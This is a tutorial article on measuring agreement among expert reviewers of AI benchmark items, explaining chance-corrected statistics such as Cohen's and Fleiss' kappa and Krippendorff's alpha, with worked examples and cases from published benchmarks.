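# Measuring agreement between expert reviewers of benchmark items: Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

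## What agreement between reviewers tells you about a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure what AI systems can do and compare them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), calls automated benchmark tests "a common measurement instrument" and links good evaluation practice to decisions about buying and deploying AI. Flawed questions make the scores used in those decisions less trustworthy.

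Each of those questions or tasks is an item. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about figures in cell-biology papers, an item is one question with its answer, and a single figure can yield several items. Builders have to define an item early, because agreement statistics are calculated over items, not figures or papers.

A wrong answer key penalizes systems that answer correctly, and an ambiguous question rewards systems that happen to choose the reading its writer intended. For *AgentVidBench* (2026), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions about videos, five people each wrote questions alone, and two colleagues then solved each question without seeing the key. This review flagged 22 questions, and the team corrected seven wrong answer keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23.

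The need is greater when a machine drafts the items, as now often happens. *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) describes a web platform for grading short factual statements that software has extracted from text. Lamichhane and Yue had four language models write statements for two small existing benchmarks, then edited the statements to fit them. Only 10% to 32% of the statements needed no changes, and 53% to 71% needed corrections, though some corrections only matched the wording to the benchmarks' naming conventions.

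### Votes and grades

Reviewers usually give either a binary approval or an ordinal rating. A binary approval is a vote to accept or reject the item. An ordinal rating is a grade on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 or the 0 to 10 scale that Lamichhane and Yue use. A higher number means a better item, but the steps need not be equal in size. For example, the step from 1 to 2 may be the difference between an unusable item and a poor one, while the step from 4 to 5 may reflect only minor improvements.

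In this invented example, three reviewers judge six items, giving each a vote and a grade from 1 to 5. In the usual notation, N = 6 is the number of items and m = 3 is the number of reviewers per item.

| Item | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept, 5 | accept, 4 | accept, 5 |
| 2 | accept, 4 | accept, 4 | accept, 4 |
| 3 | accept, 4 | accept, 3 | reject, 2 |
| 4 | reject, 1 | reject, 2 | reject, 1 |
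| 5 | accept, 3 | reject, 2 | accept, 4 |
| 6 | accept, 5 | accept, 5 | accept, 4 |

The three reviewers vote unanimously on four of the six items, or 67%. This measure ignores the partial agreement in a two-to-one split, and unanimity becomes harder to reach as reviewers are added. The usual remedy is to count matching pairs of votes. Each item has three pairs (A with B, A with C, B with C), which makes 18 in all. Items 1, 2, 4 and 6 have three matching pairs each and the two split items have one each, so 14 of the 18 pairs match. This share, 78%, is the observed agreement.

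The grades look much worse on the same count, with only 6 of the 18 pairs matching exactly. But ten of the other 12 pairs are one step apart and the remaining two are two steps apart, so the reviewers see the items in much the same way. A statistic for grades therefore has to give credit for near misses, which cannot occur with votes.

### Why raw percentages mislead

Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of the items at random and reject the rest, without reading them. Both will accept a given item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both will reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they will agree on 82% of items on average. Someone who saw only that figure would probably think the reviewers had judged the items carefully.

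This 82% is the chance agreement, the share of matching pairs to expect if the ratings bore no relation to the items. It rises as one answer comes to dominate. Reviewers who accept half of the items at random match on 50%. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives a case where 95% of the material belongs in one of two categories. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two people who match on 90% have done slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Random labels match a third of the time with three equally used categories, compared with half the time with two, so a percentage from accept-or-reject votes is not comparable with one from a five-point scale.

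Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add that percent agreement has no meaningful zero point. Agreement of 0% would require reviewers to differ on every item, which almost never happens when they work independently. A percentage between 0% and 100% can therefore be compared with perfect agreement, but not with a fixed lower reference point.

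An agreement coefficient supplies that point. Most of the coefficients in use share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator of the fraction is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible, and the numerator is how much the reviewers achieved. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on earth-science data, reports an audit in which two annotators voted independently to accept or reject 50 candidate items. They matched on 44 of them, or 88%, and the coefficient (Cohen's kappa, a version for two reviewers) was 0.694. These two numbers imply that chance agreement must have been about 0.61, since (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) is roughly 0.69. The annotators therefore achieved a little over two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance, a less flattering but more informative figure than 88%.

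A coefficient of 1 means that every pair of ratings matches, and a coefficient of 0 means that the reviewers match exactly as often as chance predicts. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of items at random would be expected to match on 82% of them, which gives a coefficient of (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. They would have to match on 91% of items to reach 0.5.

Values below 0 mean that the reviewers agree less than chance predicts. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), Krippendorff attributes these values to sampling error or to systematic disagreement, as when two reviewers read an instruction in opposite ways. With few items, a single disagreement can push the value below 0. In an example from Lamichhane and Yue, three graders score four statements and agree closely on three of them, yet the coefficient is −0.32. Eleven of the twelve grades lie between 7 and 10, so chance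 alone would produce little disagreement, and the one grade of 3 dominates the result. Lamichhane and Yue warn that a value from four items is unstable.

Chance agreement is an estimate that depends on how random reviewers are assumed to choose categories. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. If random reviewers would use both categories equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.40. If they would both use the categories at the rates found in the pooled ratings, the coefficient is 0.341. If each would keep their own rates, it is 0.348. The differences are small here because the two people used the categories in fairly similar proportions (30% and 40% in the first category) and neither category was rare, but they can be far larger. A coefficient reported without its name is therefore hard to interpret,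 and "kappa" alone is not specific enough because several statistics share that name.

### Consistency, admission and correctness

A high coefficient bears directly on whether the panel applies its criteria consistently, though people who report one often treat it as evidence that their items are good. Artstein and Poesio reason that if different people produce similar results, they have probably absorbed a similar understanding of the guidelines and will go on applying it. For Hayes and Krippendorff, the goal is data that are exchangeable with what another set of observers would have produced. For a benchmark, that means a second panel of similar experts, with the same instructions, would accept mostly the same items. This consistency is useful to a builder, particularly if the same panel or its successors will review thousands more items.

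The builder decides which items to admit using a separate rule, such as majority vote or unanimous approval. For OmniVCBench, three annotators with doctoral-level training in cell biology voted on 7,923 candidates without seeing one another's votes. All three accepted 6,077 items, all three rejected 1,303, and they split on the other 543, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.856. The builders required unanimous approval, so they dropped every split item. A majority rule would have admitted some of them, but kappa would still have been 0.856 because it depends only on the votes.

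The 0.856 therefore measures agreement on the whole pool of candidates, not on the 6,077 items in the benchmark. The rule kept only items that every annotator accepted, so observed and chance agreement on them are both 1. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the coefficient is undefined.

A single coefficient for the whole panel also cannot show which items need attention. In Lamichhane and Yue's platform, the coefficient summarises how consistently the graders apply the criteria over a session, and a low value may be a sign of an unclear guideline. To find the statements worth discussing, the person running the session looks at each one's average grade and the gap between its highest and lowest grades. The coefficient is not used to decide what enters the benchmark.

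Agreement between reviewers cannot establish that an item is valid, meaning that the key holds the right answer and the question has only one. Disagreement does reveal a problem, because at least one expert is wrong or the criteria do not fit the case. But experts who agree may share a mistake, as Artstein and Poesio observe of witnesses who hold the same prejudice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), for which three experts reviewed the conduct of AI agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, similarly cautions that showing a shared judgement applies the correct rule takes evidence beyond the agreement itself.

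In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes replicability, which is agreement among people who work separately, from accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Accuracy is the stronger evidence, but trusted standards are rare, and anyone who had one for all the material would not need the reviewers. Benchmark builders usually call in experts because nobody has an authoritative list of good items. They can therefore measure consistency, but must look for evidence of correctness in source documents, independent solutions or computation.

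Validity also has a wider sense. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats it as a property of how people interpret the scores, not of the test alone. A benchmark could consist entirely of correct items and still fail to measure an ability such as scientific reasoning. Agreement among item reviewers does not address whether the benchmark measures that ability unless the builder asked them about it.

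### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Joseph Fleiss, an American biostatistician, published the coefficient now called Fleiss' kappa in 1971, with an example from psychiatry. According to *Psychiatric diagnoses provided by different raters*, an R Documentation page on the copy of the data supplied with the statistical software R, 30 patients each had six diagnoses in five categories: depression, personality disorder, schizophrenia, neurosis and other. A second documentation page, *diagnoses*, traces the data to a 1968 study in which between 6 and 10 psychiatrists, from a pool of 43, had seen each patient. Fleiss drew six diagnoses per patient at random to make the numbers equal. The statistic takes unordered categories and requires the same number of ratings for every item, but different people can rate different items, which suits a benchmark whose builders divide the items among a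 large group of experts. It shares its name with Jacob Cohen's earlier kappa for two raters but, as Artstein and Poesio point out, it extends a still older coefficient, William Scott's pi of 1955, which estimates chance agreement from everybody's ratings pooled together.

Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic classification of newspaper articles, speeches and similar material. Hayes and Krippendorff trace it to work that Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, published in 1970. Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it can count a large disagreement for more than a small one. It works with any number of reviewers, ordered or unordered ratings, and items that some reviewers skipped. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how the coverage portrayed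 the challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 ratings out of a possible 200. Alpha was 0.48 with the four ratings treated as unordered labels, and rose to 0.76 when their order was taken into account, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

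## Collecting the reviews and choosing a statistic

How a benchmark builder collects reviews determines which agreement statistics will work later, and some mistakes can't be fixed afterward. For example, if two reviewers discuss an item before either records a verdict, no formula can recover what each of them thought independently.

### Criteria and independent ratings

Reviewers need written criteria, which two experts should be able to apply without consulting each other (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). An instruction to accept "high quality" items fails this test because each reviewer has to define the term themselves. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks for AI agents, gave reviewers three narrower questions: whether the instruction is unambiguous, whether the reference answer is correct and complete, and whether it satisfies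 every stated requirement. Separate questions also let the builder see which ones reviewers disagree on.

Jarmak recommends adding examples to the criteria, especially borderline cases on which experts first disagreed. Experts find these cases in a trial round, in which they rate the same sample independently, compare their answers and rewrite the criteria. They then repeat the exercise on fresh items, because they would agree from memory on items they had already discussed. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which six annotators worked this way until their Cohen's kappa reached 0.88.

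Trial ratings should stay out of the final calculation for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues audited their benchmark's automatic scoring, all the raters first scored the same eight outputs and discussed the wording of the criteria. The team then discarded those scores.

In the review of the tasks themselves, two people from a panel of three judged each of 96 sampled tasks, and each submitted a verdict of pass, flag or reject before seeing the other's. Where the verdicts differed, the third member decided, a step called adjudication. The two verdicts matched on 92 of the 96 tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the answers to the three questions before adjudication, was 0.86. Adjudication leaves a single verdict for each task, so a builder who stores only the final verdicts cannot calculate any agreement statistic.

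The review also led Liu and colleagues to revise 12 tasks, seven for ambiguous wording and five for reference answers that missed a requirement. Nobody reviewed a task they had adapted, but the panels consisted of the benchmark's authors and contributors. They probably shared an understanding of the project that outside experts would lack, so agreement among outsiders might well have been below 0.86.

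### How many reviewers, and how much overlap

Measuring agreement requires at least two ratings per item. A third reviewer makes a majority possible and raises the number of pairs per item from one to three, and five reviewers give ten pairs. A fixed budget of 300 ratings can cover 150 items with two reviewers each, 100 with three, or 60 with five. Five reviewers per item yield the most pairs, but 60 items may not represent the candidate pool well. Using two or three reviewers on more items is usually better for measuring agreement, while larger panels help with the decision on each item.

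Larger panels help because averaging cancels some of the differences between individuals. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which compares grades from people and language models, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade on a 0 to 4 scale and a reliability of 0.802 for the panel's average grade. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the second is an intraclass correlation, a statistic for numerical scores. Still, a builder who admits items based on the average of several grades can tolerate more disagreement between individuals than one who relies on a single reviewer per item.

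Not every item needs several reviews. In OmniVCBench, every annotator voted on every candidate, which is the cleanest design and the most expensive. Liu and colleagues reviewed 96 of their 240 tasks. In *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators assessed 3,000 questions about Chinese and US public policy, and a random 600 received a second, independent assessment. Agreement on such a subset is a fair estimate of agreement on the rest only if the builder chose the subset without regard to how easy the items looked.

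A random subset can miss the faults that matter most. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 from a stream of 1,000 items with 20 clear defects will contain about two of the defects. To prevent this, the builder can draw a set number of items from each group. Liu and colleagues took six tasks from each of four difficulty levels for each type of office work, and at least one from every source they had adapted. Such a sample has a different mix of items from the full pool. Chance agreement depends on that mix, so the builder should report the sampling method alongside the coefficient.

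The builder also has to decide which reviewers see which items. The same two people can review everything, or a panel of three can rotate, with A and B, A and C, and B and C each reviewing a share of the items. Rotation spreads the work and compares every reviewer with every other. Splitting the items between two separate pairs is simpler to organise, but A and B may settle into one reading of the criteria while C and D settle into another, and measuring agreement within each pair would not reveal the difference.

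### The scale and the "cannot judge" option

A vote suits a yes-or-no decision, takes little time and needs only one boundary in the criteria. A 1 to 5 grade records more, including which rejected items are worth repairing, but every step needs a description, or one reviewer's 3 will be another's 4. Grades can be converted to votes later but not the reverse, so grading is preferable when the experts have time for it. Asking for both takes little extra effort. Liu and colleagues did something similar, collecting ordered answers to their three questions alongside the overall verdict.

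Reviewers also need a way to say that they cannot judge an item. A cell biologist may be unable to check an answer key that depends on an unfamiliar technique, and will guess if the form requires a vote. Liu and colleagues offered such an option in another part of their work, where reviewers classified the reasons that AI-produced files had failed checks. Reviewers could record either that the check had found no real error or that the evidence did not settle the question. The team kept these answers separate because an unresolved case may still be a real error. The middle of a graded scale should not be used for "cannot judge", because a 3 should mean that the item is mediocre, and an unsure reviewer may be looking at an excellent one.

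The builder should decide before the review starts how to count "cannot judge" answers. Treating them as missing ratings is usually right, since they contain no judgement of the item. The number of ratings then varies from item to item, so Fleiss' kappa can't be used. Treating "cannot judge" as a third category beside accept and reject keeps the number constant, but two reviewers who both choose it then count as agreeing. The reasons ratings are missing also matter (see the section on missing ratings).

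### Which statistic fits which design

The choice of statistic depends on who rated the items, what scale they used, and whether every item ended up with the same number of ratings.

| Reviewers | Scale | Ratings per item | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two people for every item | Votes or other unordered categories | Always two | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two people for every item | Grades | Always two | Ordinal alpha, or weighted Cohen's kappa |
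| Panel of three or more, fixed or rotating | Votes or other unordered categories | Constant | Fleiss' kappa |
| Panel of three or more, fixed or rotating | Grades | Constant | Ordinal alpha |
| Any | Votes or grades | Varies | Alpha, in its unordered or ordinal form |

The table condenses rules from *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a paper on the reliability of tests for AI agents. The section on graded ratings explains how the ordinal form of alpha weights disagreements. Weighted Cohen's kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, but only for two reviewers.

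Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each reviewer accepts and rejects items. In the six-item example from the previous section, reviewers A and B agree on five items out of six, or 30/36. A accepts five of the six items and B accepts four. If they voted independently at random at those rates, both would accept with probability 5/6 × 4/6 = 20/36 and both would reject with probability 1/6 × 2/6 = 2/36. Chance agreement is 22/36, and kappa is (30 − 22) / (36 − 22) = 0.57.

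The formula uses each reviewer's own acceptance rate, so it only makes sense if A and B are the same two people throughout. If reviewers rotate, the "first reviewer" column in the spreadsheet mixes ratings from different people, and its acceptance rate is not any one person's rate.

Fleiss' kappa avoids this by pooling everyone's ratings, so the reviewers can differ from item to item as long as the number of ratings per item, m, is constant. One of Caban's recommendations is to use alpha for every panel with changing membership, but the decision rules in the same paper allow Fleiss' kappa for such panels. Fleiss's psychiatric example, in which the psychiatrists change from item to item, confirms that kappa can be used this way. Because m is the number of ratings on each item and not the size of the panel, m is 2 when two members of a three-person panel rate each item.

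Sources disagree about which statistic to use when the same three or more people rate everything. Some guides argue that Fleiss assumed a new random sample of reviewers for each item, and they recommend averaging Cohen's kappa over all pairs of reviewers instead. Caban considers that average a misuse because it mixes differences between pairs of reviewers with agreement about the items. In the six-item example, the pairs give 0.57 (A with B), 0.57 (A with C) and 0.25 (B with C). Their average is 0.46 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.45, so the choice makes little difference here. The pairwise values are still worth calculating, because a single figure for the panel would not show that B and C agree much less with each other than either does with A.

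Alpha would be defensible in every row of the table. Caban calculated both alpha and Fleiss' kappa for four coders who had all labelled the same 55 papers, and the values differed by no more than about 0.001. Fleiss' kappa is the familiar choice for votes and is simpler to calculate. Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ more, and the gap grows when one reviewer is much more lenient than the other. For A and B, alpha is 0.59 and Cohen's kappa is 0.57. The two are only approximately equivalent for two annotators with complete, unordered data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, treats them as equivalent in that case.

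### What published papers do

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related systems, published or posted between 2022 and 2026, to see whether and how they measured agreement.

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
| No chance-corrected statistic and no percentage of agreement | 26 |
| Percentage of agreement only | 5 |
| A statistic that does not fit the design | 11 |
| A suitable statistic without a threshold or rationale | 2 |
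| A suitable statistic, properly explained | 11 |

In five of the 11 mismatches, the paper applied a statistic for unordered categories to an ordered scale. One of these papers reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 for ratings on a five-point scale, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counted as much as one between 1 and 5. Four others calculated agreement between repeated runs of a single model, with no second rater. The remaining two combined Cohen's kappas from many pairs of raters into one figure.

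The survey's proportions do not estimate how common each mistake is in the field, because Caban chose the papers deliberately to cover nine topics and defined one of those topics as benchmarks whose statistic did not fit. Five of the 26 papers with no statistic, including James's guide, had conducted no rating study. Leaving them out changes the share with no statistic from 26 of 55 to 21 of 50. Several others, such as the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench, score answers with a fixed program, so there is no second scorer to compare. Most of the survey also concerns agreement about the outputs of AI systems, which a paper could omit even if reviewers had checked its items carefully.

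Caban also tested how reproducible the survey's coding was. Three language models from different companies classified all 55 papers from their full text and the coding instructions, without seeing Caban's answers. Alpha among the four coders (Caban and the three models) was 0.834 for which statistic a paper had used, but only 0.536 for whether that statistic fitted the design. The second value is below the 0.67 that Caban proposes as the minimum even for exploratory work. The coders' estimates of the share of papers with some failing ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and Caban's was 80%.

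So the count of 26 is fairly secure, but the count of 11 mismatches is one person's judgement that other coders only partly reproduced. Even the higher figure has a weakness, because no second human took part. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. Of the three models, Qwen was the outlier. Its agreement with Caban on the fit of the statistic was only 0.412, against 0.731 for Google's Gemma. Caban found this by comparing coders pair by pair, a check that works equally well on human reviewers.

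Whether a statistic fits depends on facts that papers often leave vague, such as whether the same people rated every item. The four coders agreed even less about the rating design, with an alpha of 0.371 compared with the earlier 0.536. Benchmark builders can spare readers this guesswork by stating the number of ratings per item, how they assigned reviewers, the rating scale and how they handled missing answers.

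### Turning grades into votes

A builder who has collected grades can use a statistic for votes by choosing a cutoff that turns each grade into a vote. Bao and colleagues did this for their policy questions, which annotators graded from 1 to 5 on clarity, relevance and faithfulness to the source. For the agreement calculation, the team counted 4 and above as accept and 3 or below as reject. Cohen's kappa on the 600 doubly rated questions was 0.841 for clarity, 0.877 for relevance and 0.827 for faithfulness.

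Collapsing the grades is a reasonable choice when the decision is binary. If an item enters the benchmark at 4 or above, the builder needs to know whether reviewers place it on the same side of that line, and the difference between a 4 and a 5 doesn't affect the decision. Bao and colleagues give this reason, saying they aimed to measure the consistency of their inclusion criteria. Collapsing the grades also keeps the coefficient from falling when reviewers differ only in how generously they grade accepted items.

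However, the cutoff treats very different disagreements alike and can hide others. A 3 against a 4 now counts as a complete disagreement, just as a 1 against a 5 does. A 1 against a 3 counts as agreement, although one reviewer thinks the question is beyond saving and the other would keep it after a small repair.

The cutoff also affects which items are accepted. In the six-item example, counting grades of 3 and above as accept reproduces the reviewers' actual votes, and a majority accepts five items. With a cutoff of 4, which Bao and colleagues used, items 3 and 5 lose their majority, leaving three accepted items.

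| Item | Grades (A, B, C) | Accepts, cutoff at 3 | Accepts, cutoff at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 5, 5, 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Observed agreement is 78% with either cutoff, but Fleiss' kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.53 even though the reviewers' opinions have not changed. A builder who tried several cutoffs and reported the best kappa would be choosing the cutoff after seeing the data, so it should be set in the written criteria before the reviews begin. If reviewers give a vote as well as a grade, the builder doesn't have to guess where they would set the cutoff.

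Bao and colleagues also do not report how many questions each annotator rejected, or alpha for the original grades. Average quality scores in their evaluation were above 96%, so few questions can have fallen below the cutoff, and a handful of disagreements could change kappa substantially. Reporting both kappa for the collapsed votes and ordinal alpha for the full grades would measure agreement on the decision and keep the information that the cutoff discards, without extra reviewing.

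## Calculating Fleiss' kappa for accept-or-reject votes

To calculate Fleiss' kappa, the builder counts how many reviewers chose each option for each item. With accept-or-reject votes, the builder only needs to count the accept votes, since the item's other reviewers must have voted to reject. It doesn't matter which reviewer cast which vote.

This example has ten items with three reviewers each, so N = 10 and m = 3.

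| Items | Accept votes | Reject votes | Matching pairs | Item agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

### From votes to kappa

The calculation begins with agreement within each item. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, write out Fleiss's formula for any number of categories. If x reviewers choose the same category, they form x(x − 1)/2 matching pairs, and the whole panel forms m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing one by the other cancels the halves:

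item agreement = sum over categories of x(x − 1), divided by m(m − 1)

For item 6, this is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 0.33. Observed agreement is the mean over all items, here (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.33) / 10 = 0.80.

Chance agreement comes from the pooled votes. The panel cast 30 votes, of which 20 were to accept, so the accept share is 2/3 and the reject share is 1/3. Two people who voted at those rates without looking at the items would both accept with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444 and both reject with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.556. With more categories, chance agreement is still the sum of the squared shares.

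Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.55. The three reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance, although their votes matched in 80% of pairs.

### A shorter form for two options

With only two options, it is quicker to count the pairs that disagree. If x of the m reviewers accept an item, each of them disagrees with each of the m − x who reject it, which makes x(m − x) disagreeing pairs. Dividing by the m(m − 1)/2 pairs on the item and averaging over items gives the observed disagreement:

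observed disagreement = 2 × sum of x(m − x) / [N m (m − 1)]

Write p for the pooled accept share. Two random voters disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which can happen in two ways, so chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Kappa equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, and the 2s cancel:

kappa = 1 − [sum of x(m − x)] / [N m (m − 1) p (1 − p)]

In the example, x(m − x) is 2 for items 6, 7 and 8 and 0 for the rest, so the sum is 6. The denominator is 10 × 3 × 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 13.33, and kappa is 1 − 6/13.33 = 0.55, as before.

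A reader can use this form to check a published value. In OmniVCBench, the benchmark of questions about cell-biology figures, three annotators split on 543 of 7,923 candidates, so the sum is 2 × 543 = 1,086. The accept share depends on how many of those splits went two to one in favour of acceptance, but it must lie between 79.0% and 81.3%, so kappa must lie between 0.850 and 0.862. The reported value of 0.856 is within that range.

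The formula can also be read as a comparison of two kinds of variation. Stata's *kappa*, the manual entry for the agreement commands in that statistics program, defines the two-option version from B, which measures how much the number of accept votes varies between items, and W, which measures how much the votes vary within an item:

kappa = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1) W)

In the example, B is 0.467 and W is 0.1, which again gives a kappa of 0.55. When every item has the same number of reviewers, the denominator equals m p (1 − p) and the expression reduces to the short form. Kappa is high when items differ from one another far more than reviewers differ about any one item. If every item received the same split vote, B would be 0 and kappa would be −1/(m − 1), its lowest possible value. This minimum is −1 for two reviewers but −0.5 for three, because at least two of any three accept-or-reject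 votes must match.

### Which items lower the value

Only split items lower kappa below 1. In the example, each contributes 2 to the sum of 6 and so lowers kappa by 2/13.33 = 0.15. Item 8, which two of the three reviewers rejected, lowers it as much as each of items 6 and 7, which two of the three accepted. With larger panels, closer votes lower kappa more. Among five reviewers, a four-to-one split contributes 4 to the sum and a three-to-two split contributes 6.

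Pair counting is one of several ways to define agreement in a panel. Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, compares it with Hubert's kappa, which counts agreement only when the whole panel is unanimous. In the example, the panel is unanimous on 70% of items, three random voters would be unanimous on 33%, and Hubert's kappa is (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55, the same as Fleiss' kappa. With three reviewers and two options, the two always coincide, because every split is two to one. They diverge in larger panels. Hubert's kappa may seem attractive for a benchmark that admits only unanimously approved items, but it treats a nine-to-one vote as no better than a five-to-five split.

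With ten items, switching one vote can change kappa a lot. The table shows every kind of change one reviewer could make by switching one vote.

| Vote that changes | Accept share | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Item 8 loses its one accept | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Item 6 or 7 becomes a unanimous accept | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Item 6 or 7 drops to one accept | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
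| Item 8 gains a second accept | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| One of items 1 to 5 loses an accept | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Item 9 or 10 gains an accept | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Changing one vote out of 30 can put kappa anywhere from 0.37 to 0.71, which is a good reason to publish a margin of error with the value (see "Judging whether the agreement is high enough"). Two of the changes leave observed agreement at 0.80 but still move kappa slightly, because they change the accept share and therefore the chance agreement.

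The last two rows have the same observed agreement, but the stray accept on a rejected item lowers kappa more than the stray reject on an accepted one. The stray accept moves the accept share further from one half, so p(1 − p) shrinks and every split among reviewers reduces kappa more. This effect becomes severe when reviewers accept nearly everything, as the next section explains.

### What the formula assumes

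Fleiss's *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971) defines kappa for items that all have the same number of ratings, though different people may supply them. If one of three reviewers skips an item, m varies between items and the formula above does not apply. The Stata command uses an extended formula that accepts unequal numbers, but it then reports no significance test if there are more than two categories. "Handling missing ratings" describes better options for a builder with gaps in the data.

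Fleiss' kappa also treats reviewers as interchangeable. Swapping two reviewers' votes on an item doesn't change kappa, because the item keeps the same number of accepts. Moss uses the term "exchangeable ratings" for ratings that don't depend on who gives them, and regards exchangeability as an implicit assumption of most uses of the statistic. When it holds, the Fleiss and Cohen approaches to chance agreement have the same true value, and Moss prefers the Fleiss version for estimating it because the result doesn't depend on who is listed as which reviewer. Kappa can still be calculated when the assumption fails, for example when one reviewer is much stricter than the others, but the builder then has to decide how to treat that strictness.

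The categories have to be unordered, and each reviewer has to choose exactly one. Reviewers can easily break the second condition by accident if they tick every fault they find in a question, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a missing source, because some questions will have two or three. Moons and Vandervieren treat each fault as a separate yes-or-no rating and calculate observed and chance agreement for each. They sum observed minus chance agreement across the faults, then divide by the sum of 1 minus chance agreement. A fault that nobody ticked has a chance agreement of 1, so its own kappa is undefined and averaging the separate kappas would fail. In their method, such a fault adds zero to both sums.

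### Scott's pi and the strict reviewer

With two reviewers, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*. Artstein and Poesio call it "multi-π" for that reason. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own acceptance rate, while Scott's pi uses the pooled rate. For reviewers A and B in the earlier six-item example, the pooled acceptance rate is 9/12, so chance agreement is 0.625 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.56, compared with 0.57 for Cohen's kappa.

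The gap widens when one reviewer is stricter. Suppose A and B vote on the same 100 items. They agree to accept 50, agree to reject 20, and disagree on the other 30. In one case, B rejects all 30 disputed items and A accepts them. In the other, each reviewer rejects 15 of the 30.

| | A accepts | B accepts | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is stricter | 80 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
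| Disagreements run both ways | 65 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The pooled accept share is 65% in both versions, so Fleiss' kappa is the same. Cohen's kappa is higher when B is stricter, because reviewers with such different acceptance rates would match less often by chance (50% of the time instead of 54.5%). Some statisticians find it perverse that reviewers can score higher by having different standards. Artstein and Poesio answer that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi measure different things. They give the example of two stock analysts, one optimistic and one pessimistic. The two will agree less often than a like-minded pair, so their advice is less reproducible, but a recommendation they both make deserves more confidence. Cohen's kappa partly accounts for that, unlike pi.

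Benchmark builders usually want to know whether another panel would make the same decisions. For that purpose, a difference in strictness is a real disagreement, because an item that A would accept and B would reject enters the benchmark or stays out depending on who reviews it. Fleiss' kappa is therefore the better choice. Artstein and Poesio reject the common advice to avoid coefficients like it when reviewers have different acceptance rates, and recommend choosing a coefficient by purpose before looking at the rates.

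However, Fleiss' kappa does not show whether reviewers disagree because one is stricter. Both versions of the example give 0.34. In the first, B accepts nothing that A rejects, so they may well rank the items the same way and differ only in how good an item must be to accept, which one more sentence in the criteria might fix. In the second, they disagree in both directions, which suggests that they read the questions differently. A builder can tell the two cases apart by tabulating each reviewer's acceptance rate, which requires storing who cast each vote. The acceptance rates also limit how high kappa can be. Reviewers who accept 80 and 50 items out of 100 must disagree on at least 30, so 0.34 is the highest Fleiss' kappa that this pair could have reached.

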